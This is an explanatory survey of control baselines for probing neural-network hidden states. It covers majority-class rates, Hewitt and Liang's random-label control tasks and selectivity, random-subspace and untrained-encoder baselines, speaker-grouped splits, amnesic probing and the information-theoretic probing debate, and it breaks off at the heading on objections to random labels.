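# Control baselines for probing: random subspaces, control tasks and grouped held-out data

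## Probes, readout subspaces and what a baseline must rule out

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier trained on those hidden states, with the network frozen, to predict a labelled concept such as the part of speech of a word or the emotion in a recorded voice. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries and at which layer. High scores are common but hard to interpret, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with how the network represents the concept. Control baselines are comparison scores that help to tell those reasons apart.

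*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) compares them instead to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials. The second comparison is better because a probe, unlike a thermometer, learns from labelled examples.

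The usual framework comes from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of probing in language processing. The original model f maps an input x to an output y, and its state at layer l is f_l(x). A probe g, trained on its own dataset, maps f_l(x) to a property z. A probing score therefore depends on the model, the probe and both datasets. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low, and what it should be compared to. The survey predates much of the work on subspaces described below, but this question still applies to every probing experiment.

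### A state, a subspace and a score

BERT, a language model trained to predict masked words, represents each word at each layer by a hidden state h of 768 numbers. Suppose a probe classifies sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. The linear probe of Alain and Bengio computes softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of 768 weights per class and b has one offset per class, for a total of 2,307 trainable numbers. For each class, the probe multiplies each weight by the matching entry of h, sums the products and adds the offset to get a score. Softmax exponentiates the three scores and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives probabilities.

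Three rows of weights suggest three directions, but two are enough. Adding one and the same vector to every row raises all three scores equally and leaves the probabilities as they were. Only the differences between rows count, and three rows have two independent differences. A probe for K classes thus reads at most K − 1 directions, which is the number that Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deletes in order to remove everything a probe reads. In the example those two directions span a readout subspace of rank two. (A readout subspace can also come from the weights with which a model produces its own answers, in which case it needs no labels.)

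Projecting a state onto the subspace keeps the part that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. If the columns of U are two perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection is the matrix P = UUᵀ (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026, *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*). Projecting a second time changes nothing (P² = P), and I − P keeps exactly what P discards.

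For example, suppose the two directions are u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, …) and u₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0, …), and the state is h = (1, 0.5, 0.4, 3, …). Then h·u₁ = 1.0 and h·u₂ = 0.4, so the projected state is (0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0, …) and the remainder is (0.4, −0.3, 0, 3, …). A probe on the subspace needs only the pair (1.0, 0.4). With weights (1, 0) for positive, (−0.5, 1) for neutral and (−0.5, −1) for negative, and no offsets, the scores are 1.0, −0.1 and −0.9, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.10. The 3 in the fourth position doesn't affect these probabilities, though it may matter a great deal to the network.

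Accuracy on the training data is very little evidence here, because a linear two-class probe in 768 dimensions can fit any labelling of 769 states unless the states happen to line up in some special way. Researchers therefore report held-out decoding, which is accuracy on data that they used neither to fit the probe nor to choose its directions. If they use the same sentences to find the subspace and to test it, the subspace has already been fitted to the answers. Naowarat and colleagues split their data into three parts, one for finding the subspace, one for training the probe and one for scoring it.

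### Why the majority-class rate is a low bar

The most common baseline is the majority-class rate. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) defines it as the performance of a classifier that always predicts the most frequent label in the test set. If 600 of 1,000 test sentences are positive, the rate is 60%.

Reporting a probe's accuracy without the majority-class rate can mislead badly. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) reports an average accuracy of slightly over 65% for its probe on Latin grammatical attributes. The average majority-class rate there is also 65%, so the probe barely beat always guessing the most common value. Taking the rate into account can also reverse a ranking. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports 93.5% accuracy for decoding named-entity labels (person,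 place and so on) from BERT, and 76.0% for the grammatical relations between words. The majority-class rates were 86.1% and 11.4%, so accuracy was 7.4 points above the baseline for named entities and 64.6 points above it for grammatical relations.

Beating the majority rule is still weak evidence, because that rule doesn't use the state at all. A probe that beats it shows that the state carries something correlated with the label, and such correlations are common. Hewitt gives the example of a camera. One can train a classifier on its pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise objects. Similarly, if a state preserves the whole sentence, a sufficiently complex probe can recover from it anything that could be recovered from the sentence itself. Alain and Bengio add that layers never add information about the input. If X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, the mutual information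 between X and Z is at most that between X and Y. But a layer can put information into a form that a simple classifier can read, which is why the restriction to linear probes matters.

Some stricter rules also ignore the network. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, give each word the tag it carries most often in the training data. This lookup table reached 71.6% on a task with 1,327 possible grammatical tags, so a probe that scored 70% on the same task would do worse than the lookup table.

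### Rival explanations and their controls

Each rival explanation of a high score calls for a comparison of its own.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the rival | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises labels | Control task: same inputs and label set, random labels fixed for each word type or other unit | The real task scores far above the control task (high selectivity) | Whether training put the information there |
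| The signal is spread so widely that any directions would do | Random-subspace baseline of matched rank | The subspace under test beats many random draws | Whether another subspace does equally well |
| The architecture or the input already supplies the signal | Random encoder: the same network with untrained weights | The trained network beats several untrained ones | What the network does with the signal |
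| The probe recognises the speaker | Group-disjoint split: no speaker in both training and test sets | Accuracy holds up on new speakers | Cues that different speakers share, such as a microphone |
| The records are not independent | Group-clustered interval: an error bar from resampling whole speakers | The gain over the baseline exceeds this wider error bar | Bias in the split, which no error bar removes |

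Held-out data only partly detect memorisation, so it needs its own control. The test sentences are new, but most of their words also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that has memorised a label for each word will do well on both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, describes a control task as random labels on the inputs. Each word must also keep the same label throughout, or memorising the labels would not help at test time. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a different control, which permutes the training labels record by record and leaves the test labels unchanged. A probe of any size should then score at about chance level, so a high score would suggest a fault in the experiment and be little evidence of the probe's capacity to memorise words.

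A random-subspace baseline projects the states onto as many random directions as the tested subspace has dimensions, trains a fresh probe on the result, and repeats this with new draws. Such probes often decode surprisingly well when the states are high-dimensional. However, a random subspace can carry much less variance than a learned one of the same rank. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space carry on average 2/768 of the variance, about 0.26%, while a learned pair may carry many times that. Jiang therefore adds random directions along which the states vary as much as along the probe's own directions, to within 20%.

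The random encoder has the longest record of scoring close to trained models. Zhang and Bowman probed an untrained recurrent network with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. With all the labelled data, it came within 3 percentage points of their best trained model on part-of-speech tags and within 8 on the finer grammatical tags. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network fell below every trained one and below the lookup table. Their explanation is that random states preserve the identity of neighbouring words, which a probe with enough examples can memorise together with the tags. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similar result outside language, where a probe for the drug-likeness of molecules scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training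 had an effect to which this kind of probe was insensitive.

A paper that uses an untrained baseline needs to specify which parts are untrained. The baseline in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) keeps the transformer blocks, which make up most of the network, at their random starting values but trains the word embeddings, the input vectors that represent words. The baseline and the pre-trained network then have the same trainable parts, so a gap between them isolates what pre-training contributed to the blocks. A single draw of random weights is also an unreliable baseline. For networks that read brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that two untrained copies differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at worst, more than many of the gains that such baselines are used to assess. Testing whether the input alone could explain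 a result doesn't require a network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also trains a classifier on just short character sequences from the text.

The last two rows of the table concern groups, which are sources that each supply several related records, such as speakers, patients or documents. If each speaker contributes twenty recordings and the test set is chosen at random, practically every test speaker also appears in the training set, so a probe may predict the label by recognising the voice. Splitting by speaker prevents this identity confounding. Grouping also affects the error bars, even when the test speakers are new. For an accuracy of 70% on 600 recordings from 30 new speakers, treating the recordings as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±3.7 percentage points. If each speaker's recordings are classified either all correctly or all incorrectly, there are in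 effect only 30 observations, and the interval is about ±16 points. The interval for real data lies somewhere between these extremes, and resampling whole speakers gives an estimate of it.

### Decodable, concentrated, used

A probing result can support three different claims that are easily conflated in papers. A concept is decodable if a probe of a stated kind predicts it from the model's state on held-out data better than the relevant baselines do. It is concentrated if a particular small subspace holds the readable information. The model uses the concept if the model's output depends on it.

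Torroba Hennigen and colleagues distinguish the first two claims. They use "extrinsic probing" for testing whether a property is predictable and "intrinsic probing" for finding where and how it is encoded. They looked for small sets of individual neurons, and on average about 35 of the 768 were enough to capture a reasonable amount of the information. A subspace is more general than a set of neurons because its directions can combine all 768.

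Two scores describe concentration. Retention is the accuracy for the concept when only the subspace is kept, and complement accuracy, which Naowarat and colleagues call leakage, is the accuracy after the subspace is removed. In the sentiment example, suppose the full space gives 72%, against a majority-class rate of 60%. With a retention of 71%, the two learned directions keep nearly all of the full space's accuracy. If the complement accuracy is also 71%, the other 766 dimensions hold a second copy of the information, and the two directions are one of several places to read it from. If random pairs of directions reach 70%, the learned pair is barely better than chance selection. Concentration in the strong sense requires high retention, a complement accuracy near 60% and random pairs that do clearly worse than the learned pair.

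Showing that a model uses a concept is harder, since a probe can decode concepts the model does not use. Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one simple model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same model trained on mixed tenses and a majority-class rate of 50%. The training and test sets shared none of the relevant words, so memorised words do not explain the result. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word embeddings. In a separate comparison, probe accuracy for this type of model fell from 83.7% to 60.1% when the embeddings were random.

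Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues train a linear probe, project its directions out of the state, and repeat until no new probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. They then measure how well BERT predicts words from what is left. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy (majority-class rate 59.3%), yet removing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing grammatical relations lowered it from 94.1% to 7.1%. But that removal took away 738 of the 768 directions, and removing as many random ones lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so very little of the drop can count as evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

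Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones. They then tried a gentler method that removes only 41 directions, taken from the differences between class averages. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. So BERT does seem to rely on grammatical relations when it predicts words, but the evidence comes from this later comparison. The researchers also put the correct labels back into the damaged states and recovered most of the lost accuracy, which makes it less likely that the removal had destroyed something else.

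Removing too little fails in the opposite way. Suppose a state holds the same yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy without loss. Jiang uses this example to explain why deleting a single probe direction does not show whether a model needs the concept. In the trained networks Jiang studied, a probe refitted after the deletion recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

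A linear probe's failure to decode a property is also weak evidence that the model does not use it, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and may use information that the probe cannot decode. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information on which a probe does no better than chance, which is too strong a claim for linear probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) says more carefully that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

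## Part-of-speech tags in ELMo: random labels as a control task

Zhang and Bowman found a near-tie between trained and untrained networks in 2018, and it is clearest in their part-of-speech scores. Their encoders had two recurrent layers, and the test used Wall Street Journal text with 45 possible tags. The lookup table reached 89.9%. Probes on the first layer of an untrained encoder reached 93.7% or 93.8%, depending on which random weights were used. The best trained encoder, a language model that reads in both directions, reached 97.0%. The untrained encoder's gain over the lookup table was therefore more than half that of the best model, and it scored higher than every encoder trained to reproduce its input sentence.

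The scores for single layers fit their explanation that the probe memorises neighbouring words together with the tags. Random word vectors, before any recurrent layer, gave about 90%, the same as the lookup table, because the probe memorised a tag for each vector. The first recurrent layer mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. With 1% of the labelled sentences, the random word vectors did better than the untrained recurrent states, at about 79% against 74.5%. The lookup table scored 81.8% and the best trained encoder 94.8%. The probe needs fairly few examples to memorise a tag for each word, but many more to memorise one for each combination of neighbouring words.

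Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training probes to predict a neighbouring word from the state, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. The untrained encoders beat every trained one, so the trained encoders' lead in tagging can't come from better access to the identities of neighbouring words. However, the check doesn't measure how much a given probe memorises, which we need to know to interpret a score of 97%.

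### Building the control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring directly how well a probe can memorise, by giving it a task that it can learn only that way. They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, ELMo1 and ELMo2, on top of word vectors computed from each word's spelling.

The control task for part-of-speech tagging depends on the difference between a word type (the word "run" as an entry in the vocabulary) and a word token (one occurrence of "run" in a text).

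1. List every word type v in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one tag C(v) at random from the 45, independently of all other types. The draw follows the frequencies of the real tags, so that common tags stay common.
3. Relabel every token in the training and test data with the tag of its type, whatever the context.

In the real task, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". In the control task, if the random draw labels "run" a preposition, it keeps that label in both phrases and everywhere else. No language model can have learned these labels before the probe's training, because they didn't exist and can't be inferred from the language. But the labels are consistent, so a probe that recognises "run" in a state and remembers its label will also label it correctly in new sentences.

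Even a probe that memorises every training label can only guess the labels of words that never occurred in training, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy. If a share s of the test tokens are words seen in training, and guessing is right on a share q of the others, the ceiling is s + (1 − s)q. With s = 0.97 and q = 0.10, the ceiling is 97.3%. The highest control accuracy implied by Hewitt and Liang's results is 95.5%, so their ceiling was at least about that high. If all the test words were new, s would be zero and the ceiling would drop to the guessing rate, q.

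Labels drawn afresh for each token could not be used to measure memorisation, because large and small probes alike would score at chance on the test data. A large probe could still fit the training labels perfectly, as networks in earlier experiments did with pure noise.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) contains an example of such unstructured labels. Its probes predict a three-way label for the state of the evidence a language model has to answer from, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 across thirteen models. After the researchers shuffled the labels, average accuracy was 0.332, and no model was far from one third. Because the shuffled labels have no structure, this result can't show that the probe does more than separate arbitrary classes, although the paper presents it as evidence of that.

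With both tasks in place, Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task,

where the same kind of probe, with the same settings, learns each task separately from the same states.

The control labels depend only on the current word, so the task measures memorisation of individual words but not of combinations of neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman explained the untrained encoder's results by memorisation of such combinations.

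### How much the probes memorised

The data came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of newspaper text, with 39,832 training sentences. Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with probes with one or two hidden layers, each with 1,000 units by default. The results below are for ELMo1 and are in percent, except selectivity, which is in percentage points. Differences of 0.1 come from rounding.

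| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 units, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
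| Two hidden layers | 1,000 units, dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The default probe with one hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the default linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones. Anyone choosing between them by tagging accuracy would pick the hidden-layer probe, even though it learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones. Its extra 0.1 points on real tags could easily come from memorising words.

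The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on random tags is high for a classifier that many researchers consider too simple to memorise. A likely reason is that a few hundred common words make up much of any text, so a probe can get most tokens right by learning only those words' labels.

Limiting the rank was among the most effective remedies. A linear probe multiplies the state by a matrix A with one row per tag. Hewitt and Liang replaced A by a product LR, in which R reduces the state to ℓ numbers and L turns those into 45 scores. The probe then reads only ℓ directions of the state. With ℓ = 10, accuracy on real tags fell by 0.2 points and accuracy on random tags by 7.2. Real tags follow regularities that many words share, so a few directions can serve the whole vocabulary, whereas each random label needs separate storage. For the probes with hidden layers, cutting 1,000 units to 10 had a similar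 effect at almost no cost in tagging accuracy. (The rank-10 result also means that a readout subspace of ten directions retains nearly all the linearly decodable tag information. Whether ten random directions would do as well is a separate question, which the experiment did not address.)

Training on only about 4,000 or 400 sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, since the probe can learn general rules from fewer examples than it needs to memorise a vocabulary. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped too, but only at particular strengths. Stopping training early made little difference for tags.

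Dropout was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. It sets random parts of the input or the hidden layers to zero during training so that the probe can't depend on any one of them. It made the linear probe more selective and the probes with hidden layers slightly less selective. Dropout is meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorised words barely contribute to that gap.

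Hewitt and Liang picked the best settings by hand and reported their results on the same development data, which slightly inflates those results. But the gains for the hidden-layer probes are more than ten points, which is too large for this inflation to explain.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The hidden layer helped most in telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the distinction is subtle. The probes with a hidden layer did worse on singular proper nouns, often labelling names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. They suspect that the larger probe picks up "ends in -s" and "is a proper noun" separately and combines them into a distinction ELMo doesn't make. If so, selectivity doesn't catch everything that an expressive probe adds, because the control task only tests how well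 a probe can memorise words.

### Random labels for grammatical links

Hewitt and Liang also tried a task about pairs of words, in which the probe must find each word's grammatical head (in "she ate rice", the head of "rice" is "ate"). The possible answers are positions in the sentence, so assigning a fixed random position to each word wouldn't work for sentences of different lengths. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: its head is the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last word.

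The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real links and 93.0% on the random rules, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words by multiplying both states with one matrix, scored 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. The paper's text has 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for the bilinear probe with dropout. Dropout thus raised this probe's selectivity more than the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang selected for it, which gave 7.9.

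Selectivity can be negative even if ELMo encodes grammar, because the random rules depend only on the word while real links depend on the whole sentence, which can make memorising the easier task. Even after tuning, the probes with hidden layers found some links that the bilinear probe missed, which suggests that ELMo encodes part of the grammatical tree nonlinearly. Choosing the most selective probe would have hidden this. Researchers later disagreed about whether to prefer selective probes at all.

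### Layers compared by accuracy and by selectivity

Several earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo1 than on ELMo2, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained encoder, a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The control scores below are accuracy minus selectivity.

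| States | Linear: real | Linear: random | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: real | Hidden layer: random | Hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, ELMo1 is 0.6 points ahead of ELMo2 in accuracy but 5.4 points behind in selectivity. The order reverses because ELMo2 scores 6.0 points lower on the random tags. Word identity is therefore harder to read from ELMo2, which is further from the input. Since knowing a word helps a great deal in guessing its part of speech, ELMo1's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech. But a control score measures how easily a probe could use word identity, not whether it did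 so on the real task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* acknowledges this limit and says that the result reopens the question without settling it.

The comparison with the untrained encoder matters more, because by accuracy alone training seems to have achieved almost nothing. The probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on random recurrent weights and 97.0% on ELMo2. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on ELMo2 have less access to word identity and must therefore rely on something the model learned. But this probe could still have relied on word identity, since it learned 88.2% of the random tags from ELMo2. Still, it tagged about as accurately on ELMo2 with less access to word identity, which makes it more likely that training contributed something.

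For grammatical links, accuracy alone makes a clearer case, without a control task. With the bilinear probe, accuracy was 79.9% for the untrained encoder, 84.5% for ELMo2 and 89.7% for ELMo1. The paper describes ELMo2 as more selective than ELMo1 on both tasks with every probe, but the bilinear probe's selectivity on grammatical links was 6.2 for ELMo2 and 6.7 for ELMo1.

It is also easy to read too much into selectivity. The untrained encoder's selectivity was 20.6 points, even though the recurrent layers that the probe was supposed to assess had learned nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be true here, but only because the trained word vectors probably place words with the same tag near each other.

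### Selectivity on current language models

ELMo has long been out of use, but researchers still apply control tasks to its successors. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models in six languages, from BERT to Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. One probe predicts a word's inflection (plural, past tense and so on), and another predicts its lexeme, or dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". The control tasks assign a random class to each distinct word form. The linear probe for inflection had the following scores on Llama-3-8B, in percent, with the control scores again found by subtraction.

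| Depth in the network | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Random labels | 87.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| Selectivity | 4.1 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 49.7 |

Judged by accuracy alone, inflection is easy to decode at every depth, but the control scores distinguish the input from the later layers. At depth zero, the state is the vector of the word's last piece, which is the same in every sentence, and the probe learns random classes almost as well as real ones. A quarter of the way up the model, real accuracy is higher and control accuracy has nearly halved. The probe could reach 91.2% at the input by memorising words, by using a shared direction for a feature such as the past tense, or by doing both, and we can't tell which from the selectivity of 4.1.

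Comparing selectivity across models of different sizes is risky. At depth zero, the linear probe learned 58.6% of the random inflection labels from BERT Base and 92.5% from Pythia-6.9B. BERT's states have 768 numbers and Pythia's have 4,096, so the linear probe on Pythia has over five times as many weights for memorising labels. Width doesn't explain all of the difference, since OLMo-2-7B has states as wide as Pythia's and its control accuracy was 76.9%. Still, part of the difference in selectivity between two models may come from the probes, and a common rank limit would reduce that part.

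The lexeme results should be interpreted more cautiously than Li and Subramani interpret them. Selectivity was low throughout (between about 0 and 15 points for Llama-3-8B), and they conclude that high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But the word form almost always determines the lexeme ("walked" belongs to "walk" in every sentence), and it always determines the control label. The two tasks are therefore nearly the same, and memorising forms is a legitimate way to do the real one. The real task is easier only where several forms share a lexeme.

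The results for the other languages fit this reading. Chinese words hardly change form, and the linear probes' lexeme selectivity for Chinese stayed within 0.3 points of zero. It rose to about 22 points for Qwen2.5-7B in Russian, where words have many forms. Li and Subramani mention that the large number of lexemes and the rarity of many of them could explain part of the difference between the lexeme and inflection results.

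Their comparison of probes mostly agrees with the ELMo results. A probe with one hidden layer of 64 units was usually less selective than the linear one; for inflection at BERT Base's input, selectivity was 13.9 points against 34.8. Selectivity needs to be reported with accuracy, as one exception shows. At the input of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe with the hidden layer was more selective, by 24.8 points to 19.9, because it learned both tasks badly and the random one worse. It decoded inflection with only 66.6% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe.

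Selectivity can also rise for different reasons as a model trains. In OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, inflection accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints, so the rapid early rise in selectivity that Li and Subramani report must come largely from falling control accuracy. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that control scores barely changed during training in two smaller Pythia models, so selectivity followed the real score. Using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the study's counts of which concepts the models learn in which order by only one in twelve for each model. When control scores are this stable, subtracting them changes the level of a learning curve but has little effect on its shape.

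The same study found negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two grammatical properties, the length of a word's link to its head and the word's depth in the tree. It explains this by noting that word identity is easy to read linearly, while these properties depend on context. The same explanation fits ELMo's grammatical links. For some statistics of word sequences, the test words were new to the control probe, so nothing it had memorised could help and the control no longer measured memorisation. Selectivity in these cases was higher than the real score because the control score was negative, which is possible with the score used there but not with accuracy.

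*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't apply to its probes, which count characters in words, because all the test words are new. Keeping the training and test words separate is in effect a group-disjoint split with the word as the group, and it prevents a probe from reusing a memorised count for a whole word. The paper also calls memorisation structurally impossible, which is doubtful. The new words are new combinations of familiar pieces, and a probe might memorise how many characters of a given kind each piece contains.

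Some researchers now require a minimum selectivity before they count a probe as successful. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its state. The paper tested whether a probe with 1,024 hidden units could read the task's answers from the states, and counted a prediction as correct when the right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses. For naming the colour of an object, the probe scored above 0.88 in all six models, but it did equally well on the control task. Without the control, the paper would have reported six false successes. The tie doesn't show that the colour information is absent either, because there are only about eight colours, and with ten guesses both scores are near the maximum. The paper's stronger claim, that none of the decoders tested could recover the colours, needs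 support from the other decoders.

Random labels work as a control only when they are assigned to units that recur in both training and test data. Words do, and so do speakers in many collections of recordings, but whole sentences rarely do. Aduah and Meyer (2025) met this constraint in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, when they probed seven models on six languages. They built a control task for part-of-speech tags, following Hewitt and Liang, and found positive selectivity at every layer in every language except Igbo. Selectivity was low in the early layers and highest in the deeper ones. They attribute the Igbo result to the models having seen little text from its language family.

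Names of people and places can span several words, and it isn't obvious how to assign random labels to such spans. For names, Aduah and Meyer therefore took the trained models' scores and subtracted the scores of the same models with random weights. For the topics of news articles, they compared the trained models with an untrained recurrent network. In Luganda, some layers of the trained models scored below that network, and they could not explain why.

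## Part-of-speech tags in BERT: the dispute over control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity to separate what a network encodes from what a probe learns for itself. A year later, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this distinction does not exist. In their view, probing measures information, the best probe is the most accurate one whatever its size, and random labels are the wrong control. Much of the dispute that followed is about what researchers should use probes to find out.

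### Probing as a measurement of information

The mutual information between a word's state R and its tag T is the amount by which seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the tag:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a word's tag given only the tag frequencies, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is also known. For English text with 16 possible tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits. A probe on the states of multilingual BERT reduced the uncertainty to 0.23 bits, so the states carry at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag, or 94% of H(T).

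This is a minimum because nobody knows the true H(T | R). A probe's average loss, its cross-entropy, equals H(T | R) plus the KL divergence, a penalty for the mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. This penalty is never negative, so a probe can only underestimate the information. To measure how much information the states carry, researchers should therefore use the best probe available. Restricting its rank or its hidden units, as Hewitt and Liang did, makes the estimate worse.

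The same framework implies, awkwardly, that BERT's states hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Processing can't add information, as Alain and Bengio had noted. BERT's processing also loses none, because two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so one could in principle recover the sentence from the states.

The proof does not depend on BERT's training. An untrained network that gives different sentences different states holds just as much information about the tags, so with perfect probes the measured mutual information would be the same for both networks. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and they doubt whether looking for syntax in such states makes sense as a scientific project.

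### Control functions in eleven languages

What one can still measure is how much more the state tells about the tag than some simpler representation of the same input. A control function c turns the state into that simpler representation, and the gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

A control function changes only the probe's input and keeps the real labels. Both control functions in the main experiments keep the identity of the word and discard the rest of the sentence. One uses fastText vectors, trained separately on a large amount of text. The other, "one-hot", gives each word a random initial vector, which the probe adjusts as it learns from the labelled data. With perfect probes, the gain would be the information the rest of the sentence adds about a tag once the word is known, which depends on the language and not on BERT.

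For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks of varying depth, width and dropout, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured its loss on test data. The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits, with percentages relative to the uncertainty without any input. The last column is for a second task, predicting the grammatical relation between a word and its head.

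| Language | Tags, no input | Tags, fastText | Tags, BERT | BERT's gain over fastText | Gain for relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
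| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

BERT beat fastText on part-of-speech tags in only five of the eleven languages. It beat fastText on grammatical relations in all eleven, but by at most 12.2%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most words are nearly unambiguous in their part of speech, which makes tagging a poor test of how well a model represents syntax.

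Negative gains come from imperfect probes. They are impossible in theory, because a state that identifies the word contains all the information in the word's vector. Sampling noise aside, the probe on BERT must have missed at least 0.13 bits in Turkish. That is nearly as large as the whole gain in English, so the small gains in the table mean little.

The choice of control function makes an even larger difference. BERT gains between 6.9% and 31.4% over the one-hot vectors, with a gain in every language. One-hot and fastText vectors identify the same word, so perfect probes would find the same information in both. Real probes do better with fastText, probably because its earlier training also covered words that are rare or missing in the labelled data. The measured gain therefore depends heavily on how easily a probe can learn from each input, which mutual information was supposed to leave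 out.

### The objections to random labels

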